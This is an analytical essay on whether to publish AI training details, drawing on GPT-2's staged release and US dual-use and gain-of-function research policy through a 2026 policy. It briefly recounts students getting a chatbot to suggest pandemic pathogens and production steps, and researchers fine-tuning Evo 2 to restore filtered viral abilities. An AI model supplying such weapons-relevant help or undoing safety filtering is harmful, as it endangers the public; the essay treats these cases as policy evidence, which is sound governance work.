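Two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, replicated the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that this cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They published their copy after the August release, between six and nine months after the original announcement. Much of their code and nearly all their hyperparameters came from Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to study machine-written disinformation. OpenAI gave few details of how it cleaned its data, so the students wrote their own rules, such as dropping documents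 shorter than 128 tokens. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets.

A student at the Technical University of Munich also replicated GPT-2. He planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Withholding it did not extend the secrecy window, because the Brown team published theirs. The least cautious group able to replicate a result determines when the window closes, though a leak can close it sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service.

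OpenAI and its partners used the delay for research. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University found that readers judged hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for both larger models was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy, though accuracy depended on the user's settings for how the model chose words.

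OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals were harder to observe. By November they had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already described and released.

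The episode doesn't settle whether the delay prevented harm, because one would expect low misuse both if withholding worked and if the model was never very dangerous. It does show a benefit of delay that the formula omits, since developers can use the time to improve their estimate of H. Publishing immediately gives up that chance, and nobody can undo publication if the estimate turns out to be too low.

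GPT-2 is also a limited guide to larger models. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs far more than students can raise, so its weights would be much harder to replicate than GPT-2's, though its training settings would be no harder to copy. Training also gets cheaper over time, so a value of p that is accurate today may be too low in a few years. Willison (2024) reported that a person could use free software to train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

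### Between full release and none

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) distinguished between choices about what to release, when to release it, and to whom. GPT-2's staged release changed the timing. They pointed out that researchers already made such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few published everything needed for an easy replication.

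Each combination needs its own estimate. If the developer in the worked example shares its filtering rules in confidence with other large developers, and this recovers four-fifths of the lost benefits, B falls to $1 million a year and withholding the rules from everyone else is worth $15 million a year instead of $11 million. But the secret may not last as long, because more people know the rules. Complete secrecy is worth $22 million over two years, so sharing is better only if the rules stay confidential for about 18 months.

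Whittlestone and Ovadya traced disagreements about publication to different beliefs about risk, about whether restriction works, and about future needs. The first two correspond to inputs in the formula. Someone who worries that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich laboratories will set B high, and someone who expects rapid replication will set T low. The formula has no input for beliefs about future needs. A person who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want laboratories to practise restricted release now, even where V is slightly negative.

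They also wanted established institutions to govern these decisions, so that laboratories couldn't cite possible misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* similarly proposed a neutral board to choose who receives early access in a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tiers of openness for model weights based on assessed risk, still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models.

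### When the misuse is another strong model

For filtering rules, one can name the attack, the attackers and some of the defences. An optimiser setting helps people train a better model of almost any kind, so the "misuse" is another strong model, which someone might then use for fraud, hacking, weapons research or defending against all three. With defenders' gains taken out of B and counted separately for each threat, the formula becomes

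V = T × Σᵢ (Hᵢ × sᵢ × pᵢ − Dᵢ) − B,

where i runs over the threats and Dᵢ is the yearly harm that defenders would prevent by using the detail. The list of threats for a filtering rule might have a few entries, but for an optimiser setting nobody could complete it. The terms would also differ in sign, because a stronger model may favour defenders in software security and attackers in fraud.

Shevlane and Dafoe partly anticipated this problem when they advised judging a strand of research by the family of models likely to follow from it, rather than by the limits of a single paper. Critics of OpenAI had objected that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but Grover and a Salesforce model called CTRL soon made text generation easier to direct. The advice suits a method for imitating voices, which leads to a recognisable family of models, but it helps less with a better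 optimiser, because that family would include nearly every future model.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom observed that basic AI research is typically not specific to one application, and he saw competition between developers as the main long-term risk of publishing it. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer has less of a lead. Suppose it needs six months to build and test a way of controlling a very advanced system. In a close race, a less careful rival would overtake it during those months. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so a formula about harmful actors leaves it out.

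Including it can outweigh everything else. If losing that lead added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, H would rise by $1 billion. That would reverse the conclusion about optimiser settings even with the other illustrative inputs unchanged. No available evidence could show whether one in a thousand is too high or too low.

Bostrom's own conclusions favoured openness more than this arithmetic does. He thought that if very advanced AI was still reasonably far off, information published now would probably spread widely before it mattered, so early openness would do little harm. It was easier to assume in 2017 that such AI was far off. He also considered sharing safety techniques unambiguously good, provided it didn't reveal too much else, a condition that filtering rules may not meet.

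#### Evidence for one threat at a time

Another response is to gather evidence about the worst threats instead of trying to list them all. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three stages of evidence about whether people will misuse an AI system. *Plausibility* is whether the system can do the harmful task at all. *Performance* is how well, cheaply and reliably it does the task compared with the tools attackers already have. *Observed use* is whether people use it that way.

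Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse of GPT-2 was plausible by training it further on extremist writing and getting ideologically consistent text. The Cornell surveys measured the model's performance, and OpenAI monitored forums for actual misuse.

Goldstein and Sastry's main example of a missing comparison is a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise hadn't tested whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. Later studies that measured the added help had less clear results.

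A developer could run a similar comparison for a training detail by giving two teams the same open-weight model and budget, giving only one of them a reinforcement-learning recipe, and measuring how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill. This would provide evidence about p and about how much the recipe adds. With optimiser settings, the same experiment would mostly measure computing time saved, and the developer would still have to estimate the harm that results from the saving. Use is harder to observe for details than for systems, because a company can monitor requests to a model it hosts but can't see what readers do with a published learning rate.

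Goldstein and Sastry acknowledged that their method works only for misuses that somebody has thought to test. In the 1980s, American analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into United States networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

#### Security by obscurity

The most direct challenge to withholding comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explained why security researchers distrust secrecy as a defence. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the design. Hall and colleagues conceded that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they objected to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding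 mistakes. They described a widely held preference for graded disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear about it first, and did not call for publishing everything at once.

The argument is strongest for filtering rules, which are themselves a defence. As with the botulinum toxin, secrecy could leave mistakes uncorrected, but published cut-offs would be easier to evade. Hall and colleagues similarly recognised that people can game the metrics developers use to train AI systems once they know them, and knew of no good parallel in security research. A developer could get some of the benefit of scrutiny by showing the rules to outside specialists in confidence.

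Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to optimiser settings. A cipher's design can be public because its users keep a separate key secret. A developer that withholds a learning-rate schedule is trying to stop other people from building their own model, not to protect its model from attack, since the schedule does little to help an attacker break in. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with nuclear engineering is closer, because a centrifuge blueprint helps someone enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. An important difference is that defenders can also use a general training method to build better tools.

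## How life-sciences policy picks out research of concern

United States officials have spent more than twenty years turning judgements about dangerous biology into a procedure that universities can follow. The rules have changed several times, but each version has had to specify what triggers a review, who judges the research, what standard they apply, and what can happen after the decision.

### The Fink report and the first policies

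In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had produced a virus that killed even vaccinated animals. This was one of the cases behind the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair. The committee named seven "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, help a pathogen spread or help it escape detection. It wanted experts to review such experiments, largely through universities' existing safety committees, and left publication decisions to scientists and journals.

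The report also led to a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. According to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), the board helped formalise the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), which the government then used in two policies.

The 2012 policy told federal agencies to look for DURC in the research they funded. The 2014 policy gave much of the work to universities and other institutions. A project counted as DURC if the answer to each of these questions was yes:

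1. Does it use one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or highly pathogenic avian influenza?
2. Does it produce, aim to produce or seem reasonably likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more transmissible?
3. Can one reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences?

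An administrator can answer the question about agents from an inventory of the laboratory's freezers, but answering the question about effects takes a biologist. The question about misuse is the hardest because it requires forecasting what other people could do with the results. The word "directly" excludes discoveries that would need many further steps. "Reasonably anticipated" refers to what an informed person could foresee, not how likely an attack is, and neither policy attached a number to it.

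Under the 2014 policy, the investigator reported any work with a listed agent, and a committee called the institutional review entity decided whether it was dual-use research of concern (DURC). The institution then had 30 days to notify the funder and 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or limit how the researchers communicated their results. If no plan was good enough, the funder could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily.

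### The H5N1 papers as a test of redaction

The government issued the 2012 policy during a dispute about redaction. The avian influenza virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two groups funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that a small number of mutations let a version of the virus travel through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

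The government asked the biosecurity board to look at both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended this before. The board reasoned that a pandemic could do so much harm that even a small chance of misuse mattered, and that the conclusions alone would be enough to alert health officials. Officials and scientists who needed the details could receive them in confidence. The board's advice was not binding, and the editor of *Science* indicated that his response would depend on whether the government set up a way to get the missing details to responsible scientists.

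Nobody managed to set up a system for restricted sharing of the details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 participants in Geneva, most with a background in influenza. They saw no quick way to settle who would hold the details, who would qualify to receive them and on what conditions. They preferred to delay both papers and then publish them in full. Influenza surveillance depends on countries sharing virus samples, and those countries expected to see what scientists learned from them. In the United States, export-control law was a further obstacle to restricted sharing. Meanwhile, about 40 influenza researchers had agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

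The board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, that knowing the specific mutations might help surveillance teams recognise a threatening strain, and that international cooperation on influenza relied on free exchange of information. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets infected through the air did not die, which made his virus less alarming than early accounts had suggested. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome.

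*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required him to obtain an export licence for the manuscript.

The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it may seem. The board changed its mind partly because of new facts about the viruses, so a more dangerous result might have led to a different vote. There was also no confidential channel, so nobody learned how well one would have worked. The stronger lesson is that the board's first advice came late. By then, the experiments were finished, Fouchier had described his in public, and journal reviewers had read the manuscripts. The advice also drew public attention to the two papers. Redaction would have hindered expert virologists less than other readers.

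### What the 2024 policy changed

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy to replace those of 2012 and 2014, along with 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. It kept the same basic test but widened it. The list of 15 agents grew much longer, taking in every pathogen and toxin already under federal security rules, and the list of effects grew from seven to nine. Research that met this test was Category 1. Category 2 covered work that could create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and it needed review by the federal department as well as the institution.

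The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that left the status of the rules uncertain. Gillum and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, described it as an instruction to OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and thought it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. NIH told its grant holders to search their own projects for dangerous work by 30 June, according to a compliance page at the University of Maine, and suspended funding for research that met the order's definition. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the deadline early that month had passed with no new policy, and the replacement eventually came more than ten months late.

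### The definition in the July 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaced all earlier policies. It prohibits federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for research involving countries, institutions or individuals of concern. It also restricts work in other countries with weak oversight. The DURC policies had mostly assumed that institutions could manage a risk once they had found it. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, started instead from the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

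A project is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
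5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also have the potential to result in "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as an event with a substantially negative outcome or "substantially negative effects, which could include an information hazard", for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. It does not define "information hazard". If the policy uses the term in Bostrom's sense, a project can count as dangerous because of what its results reveal, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory. But an information hazard is not enough by itself, because the research must also involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes.

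The same conditions apply at a lower level of likelihood to *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which can receive funding after review. Under the policy, an outcome has the potential to occur when relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Substantial risk therefore means no funding, a non-trivial likelihood means a review, and anything less can go ahead normally. The policy gives no percentages for the boundaries between these levels.

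According to a footnote to the definition, some research will help develop medical countermeasures, and reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Two reviewers who agree about a project's risks could therefore classify it differently if one expects more medical benefit.

### The procedure

Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency does its own check of the attestation. If the project may meet either definition, the investigator and the institutional review entity prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. That entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.

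If the agency is considering the project for funding, the investigator and the review entity write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Under the DURC policies, such a plan could let research of concern proceed with safeguards. The plan required by the 2026 policy must instead change the experiments so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. The policy states explicitly that the plan is not meant to allow such research.

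The file then goes to a single independent third-party review body that serves every funding agency. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. It should make a recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 for urgent cases linked to a declared emergency or national security. The funding agency makes the final decision.

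Review continues after the award. The institutional entity checks the mitigation plan at least once a year. An investigator who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

| | 2012 and 2014 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | Longer agent list and nine effects, or a potential pandemic pathogen | Any biological agent and one of seven outcomes |
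| Who judges | Investigator, institution, funder | The same, plus a department-level panel for Category 2 | Investigator, institution, independent body, funder |
| Standard | Direct misuse that one can reasonably anticipate | Much the same for Category 1; pandemic potential for Category 2 | Possible significant negative societal consequences |
| What can follow | Safeguards, a request to redact, classification, loss of funding | Safeguards or loss of funding | Changes to the experiment, refusal of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |

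Most projects will never reach the independent body, because the investigator will attest that the definitions don't apply. The body may audit up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations each year, chosen at random. At that maximum rate, the chance that an audit picks at least one of n attestations is

1 − 0.75ⁿ,

which is 25 per cent for one proposal and 76 per cent for five. An auditor must still recognise the problem, and the policy sets no minimum rate. If agencies received 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter would mean 2,500 files for a single body that also has to review the difficult cases.

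The main sanction is loss of federal funding. An institution or investigator that makes a false attestation can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report dangerous research they did not anticipate. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that this may expose institutions to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover up to three times its losses from those who knowingly make false claims for payment.

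The policy largely does not cover organisations that take no federal money. The government strongly encourages them to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so may affect future eligibility. Institutions that receive federal money must also report privately funded research of this kind to their main federal funder each year. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation.

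### Publication and computational research

The 2026 policy deals mainly with experiments and much less with publication. A mitigation plan can include telling a journal's publisher about sensitive work before submitting a manuscript, and a funder can require other steps to manage information. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. But journals only "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. The policy has no equivalent of the H5N1 board's item-by-item advice on what to leave out of a paper.

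The policy tries to make advice about redacting results unnecessary by stopping dangerous experiments before they are funded. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the prohibition as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, so a federal agency would refuse to fund them. This wouldn't prevent similar work paid for by a private or foreign funder, or a project that unexpectedly produced a dangerous result, as the mousepox study did. In the second case, the investigator would have to stop and report the result, but would already know it.

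The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers develop software or models to design new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that meets one of the definitions, whether or not the design came from a computer. A researcher could therefore design a dangerous virus on a computer without triggering review, even though the design file might be an information hazard.

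OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. This duty includes no test for deciding which computational results are dangerous, and proposals to extend the life-sciences rules to AI would have to supply one.

### Implementation by December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until mid-October, to establish the independent review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to institutions. The list of entities of concern was also due within 120 days. Institutions have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their review entities and appoint a contact. The policy is not quite consistent about the guidance deadline, because another passage gives departments 180 days for their implementation guidance.

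NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice released on the same day as the policy, uses the 120-day figure. Under the notice, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, accordingly gives mid-November as the expected implementation date.

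By early December there was no public sign of agency guidance, a working review body or a list of entities of concern. Agencies may have made progress without announcing it. But a project that NIH suspended in summer 2025 could by then have been on hold for more than a year, pending a review with no published procedure.

### Lists of agents against definitions by risk

The 2026 policy removed the list of agents but kept a list of outcomes of concern. Its seven outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy, and Wain-Hobson traces most of them to the Fink report. The government therefore overdraws the contrast a little when it describes the change as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, similarly describes a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences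 of research.

The argument against an agent list is that it misses whatever its compilers did not think of. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents, so the experiment that helped start the discussion would not have counted as DURC. No coronavirus was on the list either. Wain-Hobson approves of case-by-case oversight for uncertain projects because no number of lists can cover everything biology will produce. Lists also become outdated, and this one stayed at 15 entries until the 2024 revision.

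Defenders of lists can reply that a gap is easy to repair by adding an agent, as the 2024 policy did, and that a list gives consistent answers with little effort. Two administrators with the same freezer inventory will agree about whether it contains the Ebola virus, but they may well disagree about whether a study of some unlisted virus could have significant negative societal consequences. Slow revision had a benefit too. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH science-policy official, conceded in Senate testimony that each earlier policy was a reaction to a threat of its time. But she stressed that all of them took years of work with outside experts, and thought the result was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world.

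The main complaint about the 2026 definition is that it is too broad. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology warning that the policy's broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. A definition that covers any biological agent also takes more work to apply, because institutions must check all of their life-sciences research instead of only the few laboratories that hold a listed agent. Investigators who face a five-year penalty for a wrong answer may report harmless work to be safe, or avoid useful work that looks borderline.

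The policy partly addresses these objections by leaving room for essential medical products and countermeasures, excluding highly unlikely outcomes and sending uncertain projects to review instead of banning them. But each safeguard relies on someone's judgement, and experts disagree about the benefits as well as the risks. Gillum and colleagues report that some scientists think safer substitute organisms could provide much of what gain-of-function research offers, while some virologists reply that substitutes often lack the behaviour that matters. Allen Segal of the microbiology society would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit the research. He objects to the ban itself, so his objection would apply equally to a ban based on a list.

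Restoring the list would not remove the disagreement between reviewers. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy, which still had an agent list. Participants called its language ambiguous and its key terms unclear, and one feared that two institutions would apply the same rules very differently. The organisers invited the participants and did not ask them to classify the same projects independently, so the study can't show how often reviewers would disagree. It does suggest that the problem comes from the questions about effects and misuse, which every version of the policy has included.

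Relying on the investigator creates a further difficulty, with or without a list. The procedure starts with investigators' own accounts of their work, and Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that senior scientists with high status often resist safety requirements. The audits could correct some of this if the review body conducts as many as it is allowed. The workshop participants wanted more precise definitions and practical examples for honest investigators who are unsure. The 2026 policy has no worked examples of projects on either side of its boundaries, so investigators must wait for the agencies' guidance to see how officials would apply it.

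## Carrying the life-sciences test over to machine learning

The July 2026 policy largely exempts purely computational research, so anyone applying its test to training details has to adapt it first. The older test for dual-use research of concern (DURC) also needs adapting. Both tests start with an organism in a laboratory, and a reviewer of AI research has to decide what should replace the organism.

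### Seven criteria rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, distinguished two meanings of "dual use". In export law, the term covers goods with both civil and military uses, while the Fink report used it for research that offers large benefits and poses large risks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adopted the Fink report's meaning and saw nothing in the definition that limits it to biology. They thought the mere possibility of misuse was too weak a test, since a kitchen knife would meet it, and suggested requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

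They then took the seven effects that the United States biosecurity board had listed in 2007 and wrote a counterpart for each.

| Effect on a biological agent | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes it more harmful | Makes disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks more effective |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces defences such as fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation |
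| Helps it resist treatment or evade detection | Makes digital systems behave in ways that people can't predict, detect or reliably control |
| Makes it more stable or transmissible | Disguises malicious code or intent, and produces harmful text faster than people can check it |
| Changes its host range | Cuts costs, so that more people can misuse a model |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on AI-generated content |
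| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Gives rise to new kinds of harm, or automates known ones |

The language model replaces the pathogen in this version of the test. Grinbaum and Adomaitis answered the objection that pathogens exist in nature and AI systems don't by pointing out that the H5N1 variants in the ferret experiments had not existed in nature either. Some of the criteria match only loosely. For example, a virus's host range is the set of species it can infect, which are possible victims, whereas the machine learning counterpart concerns possible attackers.

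The machine learning equivalent of the experiment is less clear. A DURC reviewer looked at one project with one agent and could clear it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis described what language models can do in general, and concluded that powerful generative AI research as a whole should count as DURC. That label could cover both a university group comparing learning-rate schedules and a company training a model to find software flaws. This may not have troubled Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who wanted the label to raise awareness of risk without leading to a ban, but it doesn't help distinguish one training detail from another.

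They suggested that the label might lead to self-regulation, through voluntary commitments or an industry body, but did not name a review committee. They also wanted independent testers to probe models for unintended harm. Those sharing responsibility would include the programmers, the people who choose the training data, the company that sells the system and the final user. Their other recommendations include standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, with results published alongside the model, and watermarks that readers don't notice but software can detect. Nearly all of this concerns finished models and their outputs, and none of it would help a developer decide whether to publish its optimiser settings.

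Grinbaum and Adomaitis conceded that DURC rules could obstruct the open publication of models and that less established researchers might struggle most to comply. They added that earlier guidelines in biology had become bureaucratic, as scientists were asked to imagine scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. They also acknowledged that people can manipulate risk-benefit assessments, and that these are lopsided for language models because one analysis identified 21 types of harm but nobody has a good way to quantify the benefits. The framework also looks only a few years ahead, so it would miss slow effects such as changes in language and culture. They still thought the label had symbolic and political value. That may be true for a legislature, but a developer needs to decide how to classify a specific training detail.

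### Two versions of the test

A workable test has to judge one training detail at a time. One version can follow the 2012 and 2014 policies, which use a list of agents, and another can follow the 2026 policy, which uses harmful outcomes. None of these policies covers AI training, so the wording below is adapted from them and the verdicts are inferences.

In the *list version*, a short list of dangerous capabilities replaces the 15 agents. The list might include helping to make biological or chemical weapons and breaking into computer networks. A training detail is of concern if it deals with a listed capability, disclosing it would strengthen or spread that capability, and one can reasonably anticipate that someone could directly misapply it to cause serious harm.

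Under the *outcome version*, which has no list, a detail is of concern if experts would see a non-trivial chance that disclosing it would lead to one of the seven effects in the right-hand column above, and if the consequences for society could be serious.

| Training detail | List version | Outcome version |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Not caught | Probably not caught |
| Architecture and parameter count | Not caught | Caught |
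| Optimiser settings and schedule | Not caught | Caught |
| Rules for filtering hazardous material | Caught | Caught |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Caught if the tasks train a listed skill | Caught |
| Stability know-how | Not caught | Caught |
| Records of failed runs | Caught if the runs involved a listed skill | Caught if they point to a method that works |
| Bare fact that a method works at scale | Caught if the method serves a listed skill | Caught if the method makes models more capable |
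| *For comparison: the weights* | Caught if the model has a listed capability | Caught |

For an ordinary training run, the list version catches little besides the filtering rules. It catches more when the run is aimed at a listed skill. It catches a reinforcement-learning recipe built from hacking exercises, though not one built from mathematics problems, and it may also catch a single sentence reporting that the hacking exercises worked.

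Even for filtering rules, the verdict is debatable, because someone who reads the rules still has to collect the missing material and retrain a model on it, and that may be too indirect a misuse to meet the DURC test. Work on biological models suggests that experts can do this in few steps. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a later study in which researchers trained the model further on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The developers had announced what they removed, so the researchers knew what to add back.

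The list version also changes if a model, rather than a capability, takes the agent's place. Under the 2014 policy, a project met the first condition by using a listed agent for any purpose. If a model with a dangerous capability counts as the agent, every detail of its training meets that condition, including the learning rate, and only the questions about effects and direct misuse can distinguish one detail from another. This reading works well for the weights, since a developer can test a finished model for a listed capability, but poorly for training details, which the developer may have discussed in public long before the model existed.

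The outcome version does catch nearly everything, with the likely exception of the compute total and of facts about methods that only make models safer. OpenAI's report that training against an automated attacker worked for GPT-6 Astra would escape. The reason it catches so much is that strong models share most of their methods. Suppose that 200 teams use a published optimiser setting, and that each independently has a 1.01 per cent chance of building a model that someone seriously misuses. The chance of at least one such misuse is

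1 − (1 − 0.0101)²⁰⁰ ≈ 86.9 per cent,

which is far from trivial, so the setting is of concern. But if each team would have had a 1 per cent chance without the setting, the figure would have been 86.6 per cent anyway. The numbers are invented, but they show that a harm can be very likely to follow a disclosure that hardly contributes to it.

A reviewer could repair the outcome version by counting only the harm that disclosure adds, which again raises the question of counterfactual access. The test would then exclude most general methods and cover mainly the filtering rules and recipes for harmful skills. This is close to what the list version covers, but it also includes dangerous skills that nobody thought to list. The repaired test is harder to apply because reviewers have to estimate how much harm disclosure adds as well as recognise a danger.

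The 2026 policy has less of this problem in biology. Its definition of a biological agent covers only organisms, toxins and other biological material capable of causing harm, so much research falls outside it even without a list. The outcomes are also mostly definite changes to a particular organism, such as making a virus more transmissible. Nothing similar narrows the scope for language models, because a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a fraudulent one.

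Even in biology, the wording has critics on both sides. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, mentions scientists who favor tighter regulation but fear that the policy's vagueness will complicate decisions about which studies the government will support. The same wording would probably cause more trouble in machine learning, where fewer outcomes can be observed in a laboratory.

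### New pathogen data for biological models

The test carries over best to the training data itself, which isn't on the list of eight details. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed controls on data that could teach a biological model to design or improve dangerous viruses. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls of this general kind at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

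The proposal depends on a link between particular data and particular abilities, which some early evidence supports. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2 was similarly poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers behind the proposal trained it further on human viruses, and it then predicted the sequences of unseen viruses better than before.

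Bloomfield and colleagues sorted data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each step.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
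| BDL-2 | Host range, environmental stability and similar traits in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening of users, inside a secure facility |

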